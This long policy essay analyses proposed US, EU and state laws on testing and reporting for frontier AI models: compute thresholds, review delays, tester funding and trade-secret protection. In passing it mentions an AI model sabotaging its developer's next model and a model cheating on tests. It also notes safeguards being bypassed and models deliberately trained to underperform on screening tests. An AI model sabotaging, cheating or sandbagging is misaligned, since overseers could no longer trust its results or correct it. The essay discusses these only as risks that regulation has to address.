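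Events in June 2026 show that the fear is reasonable. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter covering its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found a way around their safeguards. Such a letter is a notice that a company needs a licence for exports it could otherwise make freely. Mills reported that the United States had never before applied export controls directly to model weights.

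CNA reported that Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. An export rule could have such a wide effect because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may have made it hard to keep the models available only to Americans.

Weak safeguards were a real concern, but they were not unique to Anthropic, since AISI had defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025. The two models' unusual hacking ability could explain why officials worried more about them. Politics could also explain it, because the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic and had banned it from the Pentagon in February.

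The Commerce Department formally made the decision. According to Transformer, the people who fought over it included Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Chris Fall, who then led CAISI, held technical meetings with the company and officials, with little apparent effect.

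Transformer found that CAISI also played a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials may have had good security reasons in both cases. But they published no test results or general standard, so competitors could not tell what would get their own models approved, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

Supporters of a law can reply that all this happened without one. No statute required these companies to submit a model for testing, and Trump's June executive order expressly ruled out using its testing framework as a licence. The government could act because it already had broad powers over exports, and it would keep those powers if compulsory testing were rejected. Zvi makes a version of this argument. He says the government already blocks models on a "take it down first" basis, but that the improvised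 way it does so damaged trust in American technology abroad. He would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

The FRONTIER Act would provide much of that procedure. Each order would have to include its basis and what the developer must do to have it lifted. Congress would receive a copy within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions. The Secretary could not repeat a provisional order without materially different facts. At a hearing, the government would have to show the developer the information it had relied on and prove that the evidence was adequate.

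The bill would also stop other federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to overturn such a restriction. This would have helped Anthropic in June only if such a risk was the government's real reason. Officials could still impose export controls by citing another reason, such as the danger of a foreign rival copying the technology, and the developer would have to show that this was a pretext.

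Two details in the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary considerable room to decide on political grounds. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but need not follow the advice. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before a final order, but only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on the question. A Secretary who never published any methods could therefore issue orders without testing a model. Congress could close this gap by requiring the Secretary to publish methods and to explain any decision that went against the technical evidence.

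Anthropic proposes to address the same danger by letting a judge decide whether to halt a model. Cimino said that this power was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. A president's advisers would find it harder to lobby a judge than a cabinet secretary, but the judge would have to rely heavily on evidence from an evaluator whom the developer had chosen and might be paying. A court could weigh that evidence more confidently if a government laboratory had also tested the model.

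A separate House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. Transformer expected this to help CAISI attract staff and protect it from being abolished by a hostile administration. Under the bill, officials could still ignore CAISI's findings.

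## The dispute over scope: which models and developers are covered

A reporting or testing law has to define which models and developers it covers, but "frontier model" has no settled definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several in use. Some are based on how a model compares with the most advanced ones, some also on whether it could be dangerous, and others on the amount of computing used to train it. Lawmakers have mostly chosen computing because a developer can work it out before training starts.

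### Counting the computing

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the usual approximation for training compute, C, in arithmetic operations (FLOP):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to find how to adjust each weight takes about four more.

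Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 10% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in American state laws.

One real model is even closer to the EU's line. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the formula, that is 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about 3% below the line. This figure excludes the later stages of training and some of the computation used to relate distant parts of a long text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed count by Erben and colleagues was about 7% higher than the formula's result. A correction of that size would put V4-Pro just over the line.

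The estimate of a model's training compute also depends on which parameters the regulator counts. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token. Counting all of them would give 3.2 × 10^26 operations, above even the American threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the parameters active for each token, since only those are used in the computation.

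A regulator can check the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieved. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of top speed, such a cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about 18 days and 10^26 in about six months. But the two methods can differ by a factor of two, so a regulator cannot use them to settle a case as close as V4-Pro's. Both also rely on information from the developer, and Erben and colleagues concede that comparing them would not reliably expose fraud.

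### Why the number is a loose guide to ability

For years, developers improved their models mostly by training larger ones on more text, so the amount of computing used in training was a fairly good guide to a model's ability. Newer methods have weakened that link.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Producing an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, and learning from it takes about 6N. If a model makes ten attempts of equal length and learns from one, the total is about 26N for each token it learns from. A regulator who put only those tokens into the formula would miss more than three-quarters of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count all of it, and California's law also includes reinforcement learning, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Even a correct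 total can mislead, because a little extra training of this kind can greatly improve performance, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out.

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns by imitating a "teacher" model, can leave capable models below the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count the computing a teacher uses to guide its student, but not the computing used to train the teacher, so a small student can gain skills from a teacher far above the threshold and stay below it. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained V4 to imitate them. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, the computing used to train the specialists might not count towards V4's total, although V4 got many of its skills from them.

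Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try repeatedly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that this might let a model trained with 10^24 operations do what would otherwise take 10^26. AISI's hacking tests also showed large gains from bigger token budgets. Neither the EU's threshold nor President Biden's counted computing at run time. Erben and colleagues defend leaving it out because it mostly happens after the model has left the developer's hands, but this defence does not work for models that developers use themselves.

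Better data and design further weaken the link between training compute and capability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a newer DeepSeek model, before its final training stages, matched V4-Pro at the same stage while using at most 16 billion parameters per token. If it trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, it needed about a third of the compute. These are DeepSeek's own test results, but they fit a long trend towards more efficient training.

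### A line that catches more models every year

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, had estimated that 33 models were above 10^25 and could not rule out 22 more. Only two of its numerical estimates were above 10^26, those for xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and it labelled the Claude estimate speculative.

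Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained its enforcement powers. The unit could not closely study every model above the regulatory threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

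Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's training-compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest keeping the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, so that it rises with the frontier.

A rising computing threshold suits a government that wants early notice of new abilities. But a government that wants to track every model able to help with a serious cyberattack would have to lower the threshold over time, because developers can build such models with less and less computing. It would then need many more staff. Proposals for international agreements show how much thresholds can differ depending on their purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. The lowest threshold for monitoring is 10^22, and the highest for a ban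 is 10^27.

### Revenue, measured ability and official choice

| Trigger | When the answer is available | What it can miss | What it can catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weeks before training starts | Efficient, distilled or specialised models | Older models that newer ones have overtaken |
| Company revenue | Once a year | A well-funded company with few sales | A rich company with a small AI business |
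| Measured capability | After at least some training | Abilities that testers failed to bring out | Models that do well on tests but not in practice |
| Designation by an official | When the official learns about the model | Models the official has not heard of | Models from companies that are out of favour |

California and New York combine the first two triggers, applying most duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *More on SB 53* objects that this figure counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from AI, and that economists generally dislike such thresholds because they impose different costs on companies doing the same thing. Brookings, an American think tank, reports a related worry about a "regulatory cliff", where a little growth brings many new duties. Lawmakers could reduce this jump by asking every developer above the compute threshold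 for a short notice and requiring expensive work, such as audits, only from the richest.

All numerical thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this is true in every area of policy, and that governments use thresholds anyway to keep rules narrow and proportionate. It agrees that thresholds need updating. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a full vote in Parliament. California's lawmakers considered letting the attorney general adjust the state's definition but removed that power from the bill before passing it.

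Designation can correct some of these errors, since it lets the European Commission add a model below the compute threshold. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a provider can contest its classification by arguing that its model lacks the abilities in question, or that it has them but poses no systemic risk. The American executive order of June 2026 relies mainly on designation by the NSA's director. Companies can plan around a published threshold more easily than around an official's judgment, especially when the criteria are classified.

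### Testing a model to decide whether to test it

Although a capability trigger seems to suit laws meant to find dangerous abilities, it requires the government to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. Belfield adds that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, by which time somebody may already have stolen or misused it.

Compute can serve as a first filter. Developers of all models above a modest compute threshold would run a few cheap tests, and only models that scored well would go on to expensive ones such as AISI's cyber ranges. Ansari describes a growing view among researchers that compute thresholds are useful for initial screening but inadequate alone. The filter would still miss a dangerous model below the threshold.

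*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. If testers found that models trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could now complete attacks that once required models trained with ten times as many, the government would lower the threshold. Testers would have to examine some models below the threshold to notice this, and they could use open-weight models for this.

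A government can also investigate any model whose scores on a varied set of public tests are unusually high for its reported computing power, as Erben and colleagues suggest. A developer could evade this check by training the model to do badly on the tests, but it would lose scores that help to sell the product.

General scores would still miss a specialised model that was weak at most things but very good at designing viruses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the possibility of several triggers, one for general ability and others for particular dangers, any one of which would bring a model into scope. This seems the best answer to the circularity, because cheap tests and training data can point to a dangerous speciality before anybody pays for a full evaluation.

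### Models that companies use internally

Most product laws apply when a company sells something, which makes them a poor fit for models that a developer only uses internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three resulting problems. The law may be unclear about whether it applies, the model may change faster than the rules require it to be reassessed, and outsiders may not know the model exists.

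In the EU, the first problem is recital 97 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) discusses two ways the Act might still apply. Building the model into an internal AI system might count as placing it on the market, or a court might read "placing on the market" to include use in the provider's own business. Both arguments look harder to make about a model that an American company uses only in California.

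Internal use is also hard to define. Most writers mean the use of models available only within the company. Charnock and colleagues mean the use of models for privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can also buy them. Their definition fits the danger better, since a model sold to the public can still sabotage its developer's next model.

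Developers may object that testing every internal version would be a burden. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They consider this manageable because leading companies already run the relevant tests for public releases.

### Open weights and modified models

According to CSIS's *DeepSeek*, the EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but models above 10^25 FLOP of training compute must meet the systemic-risk duties even if they are open. There is good reason to include open models, because a report that arrives with an open model's release comes too late to prevent misuse. An exemption would also encourage companies to publish their weights to avoid the rules.

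It is less clear who should be responsible once other people change the model. SB 1047, a failed California bill, would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is less than a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. Almost no fine-tuned version would therefore have counted as a new model, even if its makers had removed the safeguards.

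Combining models creates another gap. Erben and colleagues propose counting only the largest component, so a developer could combine ten models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, into one that still counted as 9 × 10^24. They acknowledge that developers could exploit this but say they had seen no evidence of it.

A law's coverage could instead depend on whether a modification changed what the model does. That would be a better guide to danger, but somebody would have to test the modified version. The developer could do this for closed models. Thousands of people may modify an open model, so the practical choice is to require the original developer to test how easily others could make it dangerous.

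### Foreign developers and start-ups

V4-Pro combines several of these difficulties. It is Chinese, anyone can download it, and its hacking ability matched that of closed models released a few months earlier. By the simple formula, it falls just below the EU's threshold and far below the American one. The Commission could still designate it, but the American state laws give regulators no similar power. Pinsent Masons reported that the rise of DeepSeek's earlier models had already led EU policymakers to consider changing their threshold.

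A government can pass a law that covers foreign developers more easily than it can make them comply. Cloud companies could help check a developer's figures, but Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Developers might also learn to spread training across many small clusters, which Barnett identifies as one of the main ways to evade a threshold. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, making them smaller, or asking internet providers to watch for unusual traffic. Each of these measures would extend monitoring well beyond a handful of AI companies.

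Domestic companies can reasonably complain that they would bear costs their foreign rivals would not. But incomplete coverage of foreign models would not make information about American models less useful, since American models were still the most capable in late 2026.

In California, the Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The legislature first added a $100 million revenue threshold to protect start-ups. A later Assembly analysis says lawmakers then narrowed the bill to address opposition. They raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The companies disagreed about the law. Anthropic supported it early, though it would have preferred a federal rule, according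 to Shen and Lim in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

Belfield argues that a compute threshold already protects small companies, because anyone who can afford a frontier training run can afford the paperwork. This argument is more convincing for a threshold of 10^26 operations than for one of 10^25. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and the price of computing falls by about a quarter each year. Epoch's list of models above the EU's threshold includes several from Mistral and Inflection, companies that were far smaller than Google or Microsoft. Such a start-up might find a full safety programme expensive compared with the training.

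Exempting start-ups completely would be risky, because a company with few sales can still build a dangerous model. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* still included which companies to cover among the decisions California faced in implementing SB 53.

### National-security abilities or wider harms

People also disagree about which dangers a law should cover. The main developers' safety policies concentrate on hacking, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Even for these three, companies set their danger levels in different ways and explain them poorly. Automated AI research also differs from the other two because it causes no particular harm by itself but could make other harms worse.

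A narrow list of dangers has practical advantages. Governments have classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack, testers can measure some of the relevant abilities, and few models are capable enough to pose these dangers. Politicians who disagree about bias or free speech may still agree about biological weapons. Proposals for American testing laws have mostly kept to such dangers.

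Critics of a narrow list point out that AI can hurt people without threatening national security. An employer's software may reject qualified applicants because of their race, for example, and a chatbot may encourage a vulnerable person to harm themselves. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a British law to cover severe risks to human rights. AISI's current work would reveal little about several of these risks.

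These wider harms often depend more on how people use a system than on how capable it is. A hiring tool that uses a tiny fraction of the computing power set by any threshold can still discriminate, so a frontier-model law that covered discrimination would miss most of the systems that cause it. The EU uses separate rules for this reason. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that the AI Act classifies high-risk systems by intended use, such as education or credit scoring, and judges general-purpose models by their capabilities and potential impact.

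Persuasion is harder to assign to one law because testers can measure it as an ability, but the harm depends on who deploys a model and how many people it reaches. A frontier-model law could require developers to report persuasion tests and leave particular campaigns to election or consumer law. That would add one subject to the reports without extending the law to every chatbot company.

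## The dispute over cost and delay

Developers often object to the cost of reporting and testing, but that cost varies greatly with what a law requires. A report takes staff time. Tests also take engineers and computing power, and a compulsory wait before release can cost a company sales. Several governments may ask for the same work, and each government has to pay for its own testers.

### Paperwork

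In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on large training runs. It estimated in the Federal Register that the reports would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, divided those 5,000 hours among the 15 companies that might have qualified and got 333 hours each. This is the lowest average the figures allow, although the Chamber called it a maximum. If only five companies had qualified, each would have needed 1,000 hours, about half a year's work for one person.

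After surveying its members, the Chamber objected that the estimate "understates the burden", but it did not give an estimate of its own. It said a company would have to coordinate its lawyers, the staff who forecast customers' demand for computing, and the teams that run its computers, build its models and test them.

At an assumed $200 an hour, 1,000 hours cost $200,000, or 0.04% of the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws. If Commerce's estimate was far too low and each company needed 5,000 hours, the cost would be $1 million, or 0.2% of the threshold. The largest developers earn many times the threshold, so the cost of paperwork alone is a weak reason to exempt them from reporting.

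The Chamber wanted annual reports instead. But at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, models' hacking time horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, so an annual report could be badly out of date. The proposal also let a company with nothing new to report confirm that. The deadlines for follow-up questions might have been a bigger nuisance, since a company would have had only 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one.

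ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) objected instead that reporting could "disproportionately burden open-source AI projects", which do not fit traditional ideas of ownership and possession. Commerce planned to ask who owned and held a model's weights, which is awkward to answer when anyone can download them. But few small projects would have had to answer. A training run large enough to qualify would cost about $70 million by Erben and colleagues' estimate of training costs, so any open project that did one would need a rich backer.

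### Engineers and computing

Running an existing test can be cheap. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per success, a hundred runs on AISI's Zero Energy range would cost about $43,000. But building such a range takes months, and tests on people need far more labour. A law requiring every developer to repeat Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial for every model would be expensive, and much of the work would be redundant.

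Testers may also need help from the developer's engineers, who have other work to do just before a launch. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official as saying that earlier government evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies. The official said the government now felt ready to test models itself. If so, a government that spends more on skilled testers can take up less of the engineers' time.

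### What a month's delay costs

A wait before release can hurt a developer much more than paperwork does, because few models stay ahead for long. Epoch AI ranks models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then led in turn up to June 2026, and their median lead lasted about seven weeks.

The table compares several review periods with that lead and with four months, the smallest lead that American models have had over Chinese ones since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure.

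| Time before release | Share of a seven-week lead | Share of a four-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days (Senator Mark Warner's bill) | 43% | 17% |
| 30 days (American AI Security Act) | 61% | 25% |
| 60 days (the same bill, with its extension) | 122% | 49% |
| 90 days (dropped White House draft) | 184% | 74% |

The seven-week figure exaggerates how quickly rivals catch up. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, even when a company replaces its own model. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro led for 58 days until OpenAI released GPT-5, which led for 61 days until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro.

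The effect of a delay also depends on whether competitors face the same delay. Suppose company A has a model ready on 1 March and company B has a better one ready on 19 April, 49 days later. If only A has to wait 30 days, its lead shrinks to 19 days. If only A has to wait 60 days, B releases first. But if both wait 30 days, A releases on 31 March and B on 19 May, so A keeps its 49-day lead.

A shared delay still postpones both companies' sales by a month, and it leaves their relative positions unchanged only if the reviews take equally long. If A's review took 60 days and B's took 30, A's lead would again fall to 19 days, so developers have good reason to want fixed deadlines. A review also delays sales less if it overlaps with the developer's own final checks.

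Penalties have to be large enough to make waiting worthwhile. Warner's bill would require developers to give the NSA model weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for noncompliance, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so at the minimum fine it might make more money by releasing early and paying than by waiting.

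Chinese competitors might not have to wait at all. Trump made this argument when he postponed the 90-day draft hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried that it could hurt American companies competing with China. The draft was for a voluntary scheme, so the objection applies more strongly to a compulsory one.

Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months, so a 30-day review would typically cut the American lead in released products by about a seventh. The technical lead might shrink less, because a developer could keep using its model to build the next one during the review. A law could apply the same wait to Chinese models sold in the United States, but it could do little about open weights that Americans download from abroad.

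### Users and defenders

When a release is delayed by a month, customers go without a better model that might have written their software faster or answered their questions more accurately. Network defenders may lose more, because they use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the public could use it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. AI probably found many of them, although the timing alone does not prove it. Disclosing a flaw protects people only once they install the fix.

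This is an argument for giving defenders early access, and a review need not prevent that. The postponed White House draft would have helped security testers in sectors such as finance and healthcare get access to new models. Under the order Trump signed in June, the government reviews a model before its release to partners, so the review could delay defenders' access too.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. A defender who gets a closed model 30 days late therefore loses about a quarter of the time before attackers can download a comparable open one. Congress could avoid most of that loss by letting vetted defenders use a model while the government tests it.

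### Whether the testers can keep up

CAISI has about $15 million this year, Transformer reported. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press put the funding ratio at about eight to one, apparently because it left out the loan. By either ratio, AISI's budget is $80 million to $90 million a year.

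The American centre therefore has less money to test every leading company's models than a developer at the $500 million threshold earns in two weeks. The $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act is the most that House appropriators' ceiling allows. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

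A small budget matters most under OpenAI's framework and the American AI Security Act, which let a developer release its model once the testers' deadline passes. When the centre finishes every review on time, developers cannot release a model before the results are ready. But if it can finish only half of the reviews by the deadline, developers can legally release the other half of the models without a full test.

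Developers also tend to release models in clusters. Epoch AI's data show five releases by four American developers between 8 and 23 April 2026: Meta's Muse Spark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. If developers had submitted each model 30 days before release to a centre that could test two at a time, and each test took 30 days, the centre would have finished only Muse Spark and Opus 4.7 on time.

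A 30-day extension would have let the tester finish testing Grok 4.3 Beta and GPT-5.5, each about three weeks after its planned release. GPT-5.5 Pro would have come out a month late and still not fully tested. A tester with too few staff can therefore delay releases and still let models through without full testing. With enough staff to test five models at once, the tester would have fully tested every model without delaying any release.

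Congress could instead keep a model off the market until the centre finished testing it, but developers would then face delays caused by the government's understaffing. Those delays would give them a reason to lobby for a bigger budget for the centre, whereas a developer reluctant to be tested has a reason to prefer a small budget if the testing deadline expires. A compromise would let the developer release an untested model only to approved customers until the centre caught up.

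Governments also have to pay for acting on the results. Josh Gottheimer, the sponsor of the American AI Security Act, wants Congress to ensure that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has enough staff and money to help defend hospitals, water systems and electric grids, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

### Several governments at once

From January 2027, a large developer that has a serious incident may have to report it to one office in California, one in New York, two in Illinois, and the EU's AI Office. The American deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days. If dealing with each of the five offices took 1,000 hours of staff time a year at $200 an hour, the total cost would be $1 million. A large developer can afford that, but its security staff would be filling in several forms while still trying to contain the incident.

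Khan notes that the state laws, the EU's code and the companies' voluntary commitments use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats. These differences add to the work. Duplicate tests would be worse than duplicate forms because the delays could add up. If Britain and the United States each required a 30-day review, and Britain could start only after the American review ended, the developer would wait 60 days, longer than the typical lead.

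Many American lawmakers have wanted Congress to override state laws. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the draft Great American AI Act, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". So far only three states have passed such laws, and the laws are quite similar.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its co-sponsor Lori Trahan proposed instead a "federal floor" that would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026).

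*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by 4 December there were three serious federal bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Two of them are a draft called the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. A federal law that sets only a minimum leaves states free to go further, but developers must then follow two sets of rules wherever a state does so.

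### Ways to reduce the cost

A shared incident form would remove much of the duplication without weakening any state's law. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition of an incident, so a developer could send one report to all three by the earliest deadline and add any extra information a particular state requires.

Governments can also share testing software. AISI gives away Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that sustained public support for Inspect would significantly lower costs for new testing firms. That support would also make it easier for one government to repeat another's test.

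Mutual recognition would go further, with one government accepting another's results instead of testing the model again. AISI and CAISI have worked together on Kimi K3, but doing so with an unreleased American model would be harder, because the White House wanted its own testers to go first and the American hacking threshold is classified. Two governments might still agree to share routine tests and keep only the secret ones separate.

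Fees could pay for a larger testing body. New York already plans to charge large developers a share of its new office's costs. If the five companies with CAISI agreements split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, or 4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A fee based on revenue would be fairer to smaller developers. Either way, a testing body that depended on a few companies for its income might be reluctant to offend them.

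Start-ups are the hardest case. Khan calls compulsory audits and tests a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to join the frontier, and OpenAI's framework does not specify who would pay. Lawmakers have mostly responded with exemptions. The Great American AI Act draft would require safety frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and would cover an operator offering such a system to others only if the operator also had at least $500 million in revenue from it.

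The government could run its existing tests on small developers' models free of charge instead of exempting those developers. The automated tests would cost it little to run.

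## The dispute over secrecy

Compulsory reports and tests would show a company's secrets to more people. Developers fear that a government could leak their trade secrets, plans for unreleased products, security weaknesses, or model weights. Critics of the present system complain instead that governments already know a good deal about frontier models but tell the public little.

### What a tester has to hold

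To find out what a model can do, a tester has to give it tasks and read everything it writes, preferably with the safeguards off and a large token budget. The tester does not need a copy of the weights, the source code or the training data for this, though some other checks require more access.

| Purpose | What the tester needs | What can stay with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Measure skill at hacking or biology | Remote use of a version without safeguards, including its full reasoning | Weights, source code, training data |
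| See how long safeguards hold | Remote use of the product as it will launch | The same |
| Look for hidden ability | Permission to fine-tune the model on the developer's computers | Weights, training data |
| Study the network's internal activity | The weights, or a way to run the tester's own code beside them | Training data |
| Check the amount of training compute | Chip counts, running times and token counts | The text the model trained on |

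Even testers who only use a model remotely learn that a new model exists, roughly when it will launch and how good it is, which a competitor would like to know. Charnock and colleagues warn that reported figures on how a developer divides its computing between internal and public models could also expose its research strategy and push rivals to speed up their own internal work.

The risk to a developer's model weights depends on the bill. The Hawley–Blumenthal and Warner bills would let the government obtain the weights, though most of the tests in the table can be run without them.

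### Protecting what the government receives

In a remote test, every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can log each one and cut off an account that shows unusual activity. The August framework reportedly requires the government to keep similar logs.

If the government does hold a copy of the weights, it can limit how much data leaves the building. Kimi K3, the Chinese open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges produces at most about 0.4 gigabytes of text, at roughly four bytes per token. If the computer holding the weights could send out only 4 gigabytes a week, testers could take away the records of ten such runs each week, but a thief would need more than 13 years to copy out a model the size of Kimi K3.

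Testing on the developer's premises avoids the extra copy. Illinois will let developers require auditors to read their documents on site. With on-site testing, though, the developer might see the test questions, and a model trained on them would get a misleadingly high score. CAISI has been looking for ways to avoid this. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that CAISI began working in March with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

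One such technique is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read the data inside. The developer loads the model, the tester loads the questions, and both get the score. But if the enclave releases only the score, the tester cannot read the transcripts to check whether the model cheated.

Staff are another source of leaks. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, where staff need security clearances. A clearance is meant to screen out people who might pass secrets to a foreign power, and offers less protection against a tester who later takes a job with a competitor. This is a realistic worry in such a small field: Transformer noted that Collin Burns, CAISI's director for four days, had worked at Anthropic, and that its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI. A developer could reasonably ask that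 anyone who tests its unreleased model not work for a rival for a year or so afterward.

A developer may also worry about how the government will use the model. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, so it might want to use a model that is good at hacking as well as test it. Trump's June order makes government access subject to "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure, but leaves the details to the private framework.

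The American Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when a company normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public-records law.

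A federal employee who leaks a trade secret can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. These penalties may deter a careless official, but only if investigators can trace the leak, which is one reason the logs matter. They would not deter a foreign intelligence service from breaking into the agency. The best protection against that kind of theft is to give the agency a copy of the weights only when a test requires one.

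### Trade secrets and the Monsanto case

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court decided how this applies to trade secrets that a company gives to a regulator. Monsanto, a chemical company, had to submit research data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. It sued because the law let the agency use the data to evaluate competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public.

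The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken them depended on what the law promised when Monsanto handed them over, and Congress had changed the rules twice:

- Before October 1972 the law made no firm promise of secrecy, so disclosing data from that period was not a taking.
- From then until the end of September 1978, companies could mark data as a trade secret and the law promised to protect it. Disclosing that data could be a taking.
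- After that, the law told companies in advance what the agency could use and disclose. A company that submitted data anyway, in return for the right to sell its product, could not complain.

The Court also refused to block the disclosures, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

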